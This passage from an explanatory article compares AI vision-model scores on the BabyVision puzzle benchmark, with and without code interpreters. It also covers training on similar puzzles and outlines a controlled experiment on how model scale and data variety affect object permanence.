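The increase since January is too large to be consistent with a fixed ceiling near the models' early scores. The table shows published results from Chen and colleagues, Alibaba Cloud and Qwen, and figures from Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), which reproduces Qwen's August announcement in translation. Some models could also use a code interpreter to write and run programs while working on a question. All scores are percentages.

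| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22.2 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4 | 81.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0 | 91.3 |

Newer models have come out since August, so these are not the limits of what AI can do now.

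The most informative comparison is between Qwen3.6-27B, released in April, and Qwen3.8-27B, released in August. Both have 27 billion parameters, so size can't explain why the score without code rose from 28.9% to 65.7%. That is almost five times the improvement Qwen3-VL got from having 59 times as many parameters. Both models build on Qwen3.5, so changes in training are the most likely cause, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the amount of data, its variety and the training method. The newer model may also think for longer.

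Size may still have helped. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. It scored 16 points higher than the 27-billion-parameter version without code, but less than 6 points higher with code. Both models are from the same generation, but only the larger one is a mixture of experts, and their training may also have differed.

Even a large gain on BabyVision might not extend to other visual tasks. From Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, rose only from 84.1% to 85.9%. On ERQA, which tests the kind of reasoning a robot needs in physical space, it rose from 62.5% to 65.5%. We might expect larger gains on both tests if the model had become much better at understanding scenes in general. BabyVision's puzzles have been public since January, and developers can easily make similar ones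 for training.

Results from VLMsAreBiased also suggest that a model can do well on BabyVision without doing well on other visual tests. Like Concept Hacking, VLMsAreBiased uses familiar pictures with an unexpected change, such as an animal with an extra leg. In Tabbit's figures, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 64.7% on BabyVision without code but only 36.6% on the altered pictures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored much lower on BabyVision, at 28.4%, but somewhat higher on the altered pictures, at 43.8%. Qwen3.8-Max, however, scored 82.0% on BabyVision and 88.3% on the altered pictures, so its improvement was not limited to one test.

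### Thinking and writing programs

Extra computation at answer time leaves the weights unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' test of Qwen3-VL-235B, the thinking version scored 22.2% and the version that answers directly scored 19.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from puzzles about fine visual differences. The thinking version did slightly worse on spatial perception, scoring 20.9% compared with 23.4%. The two versions were trained separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking.

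A code interpreter made far more difference, raising Claude Fable 5's score from 42.5% to 90.5% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 28.4% to 81.2%. The models must already have been able to retrieve enough knowledge from their weights to work out what a puzzle required and write a program for it, or the interpreter would not have helped.

However, a program can also do the part that is hard for the network. It can follow a tangled line by checking which neighboring pixels have the same color and moving along them one by one. The network then doesn't have to track the line itself, just as open models didn't have to follow the cup when a separate program tracked it for them. The adults had no such help. Scores with code are good evidence that a model can solve the puzzles, but scores without code better measure what the network can see and track by itself.

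### Practice on similar puzzles

Chen and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model reinforcement learning on 1,400 new puzzles of the same general kinds. Its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, slightly above that of the 32-billion-parameter model without this training. Three days of training on eight processors raised the score as much as quadrupling the model's size. Accuracy on one type of pattern puzzle almost doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%.

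The tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues think this is because the training mainly encourages longer reasoning in words, and the exact path of a curve is hard to put into words. If they are right, the training method matters because it rewards a model for using some kinds of information more than others. The recurrent model that solved long shell games avoided a similar limit by carrying visual results forward without describing them.

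Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, found large differences between models of the same size. They trained several open models on 3,743 puzzles of the kind found in early education, such as working out which of several overlapping shapes is on top. These are the results for the four models with 7 billion parameters, in percent:

| Model | Before practice | After practice |
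|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32.86 | 52.01 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 25.06 | 39.57 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 17.50 | 21.23 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.68 | 19.08 |

All four models practiced on the same puzzles, but one gained 19 points and another less than 2. Their earlier training and design evidently affected how much they could learn from practice. After practice, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 44.60% without practice on a different sample of the puzzles.

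This is not yet evidence of a general skill. The researchers made most of the pictures from 86 templates, for example by replacing animals with fruit, so the test probably repeated many layouts from the models' training. Two five-year-olds both gave the right answer to 96 of 100 questions, presumably without thousands of practice puzzles.

### A controlled experiment

To find out what each kind of scale does for object permanence, researchers would have to train a set of models from scratch and change one thing at a time. Stories whose endings depend on a hidden object would work here too:

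| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1, 4 or 16 billion | The stories and the training method |
| Amount of data | 100,000 or 1 million stories | The number of kinds of situation |
| Variety of data | 10 or 100 kinds of situation | The total number of stories |
| Training method | With or without rewards for correct answers | The model's size and the stories |
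| Computation at answer time | No thinking or up to 1,000 tokens | The trained model |

A larger model trained on the same stories uses more compute, so the researchers would also need a version of the experiment that fixes compute and gives larger models less text. They should train each combination several times, starting from different random weights, since a difference of a few points could be luck. Saving copies of the models during training would show the effect of more data at a fixed size. Tan and colleagues know of no prominent family of multimodal models whose developers have released such copies.

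As with the video models, the test should use kinds of situations that never appeared in training. Some questions should include a misleading cue, such as another character pointing to the wrong place, to check whether the model still answers based on where the object is. A matched set of questions about distinctive facts would show whether increasing model size improves answers about facts more than answers about object permanence.

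If accuracy on the new situations rose with parameters alone, the claim that scale is not enough would be wrong, at least for this concept. If it rose only with variety, adding parameters and more of the same stories would not close the gap. Neither result would show that dispersal was responsible. To test that, the researchers would also have to measure how widely each network stores the concept, for example from loss curvature, and compare models that encode it equally well. If Luo and colleagues' premise is right, the larger networks should store the concept more diffusely and use it less reliably.
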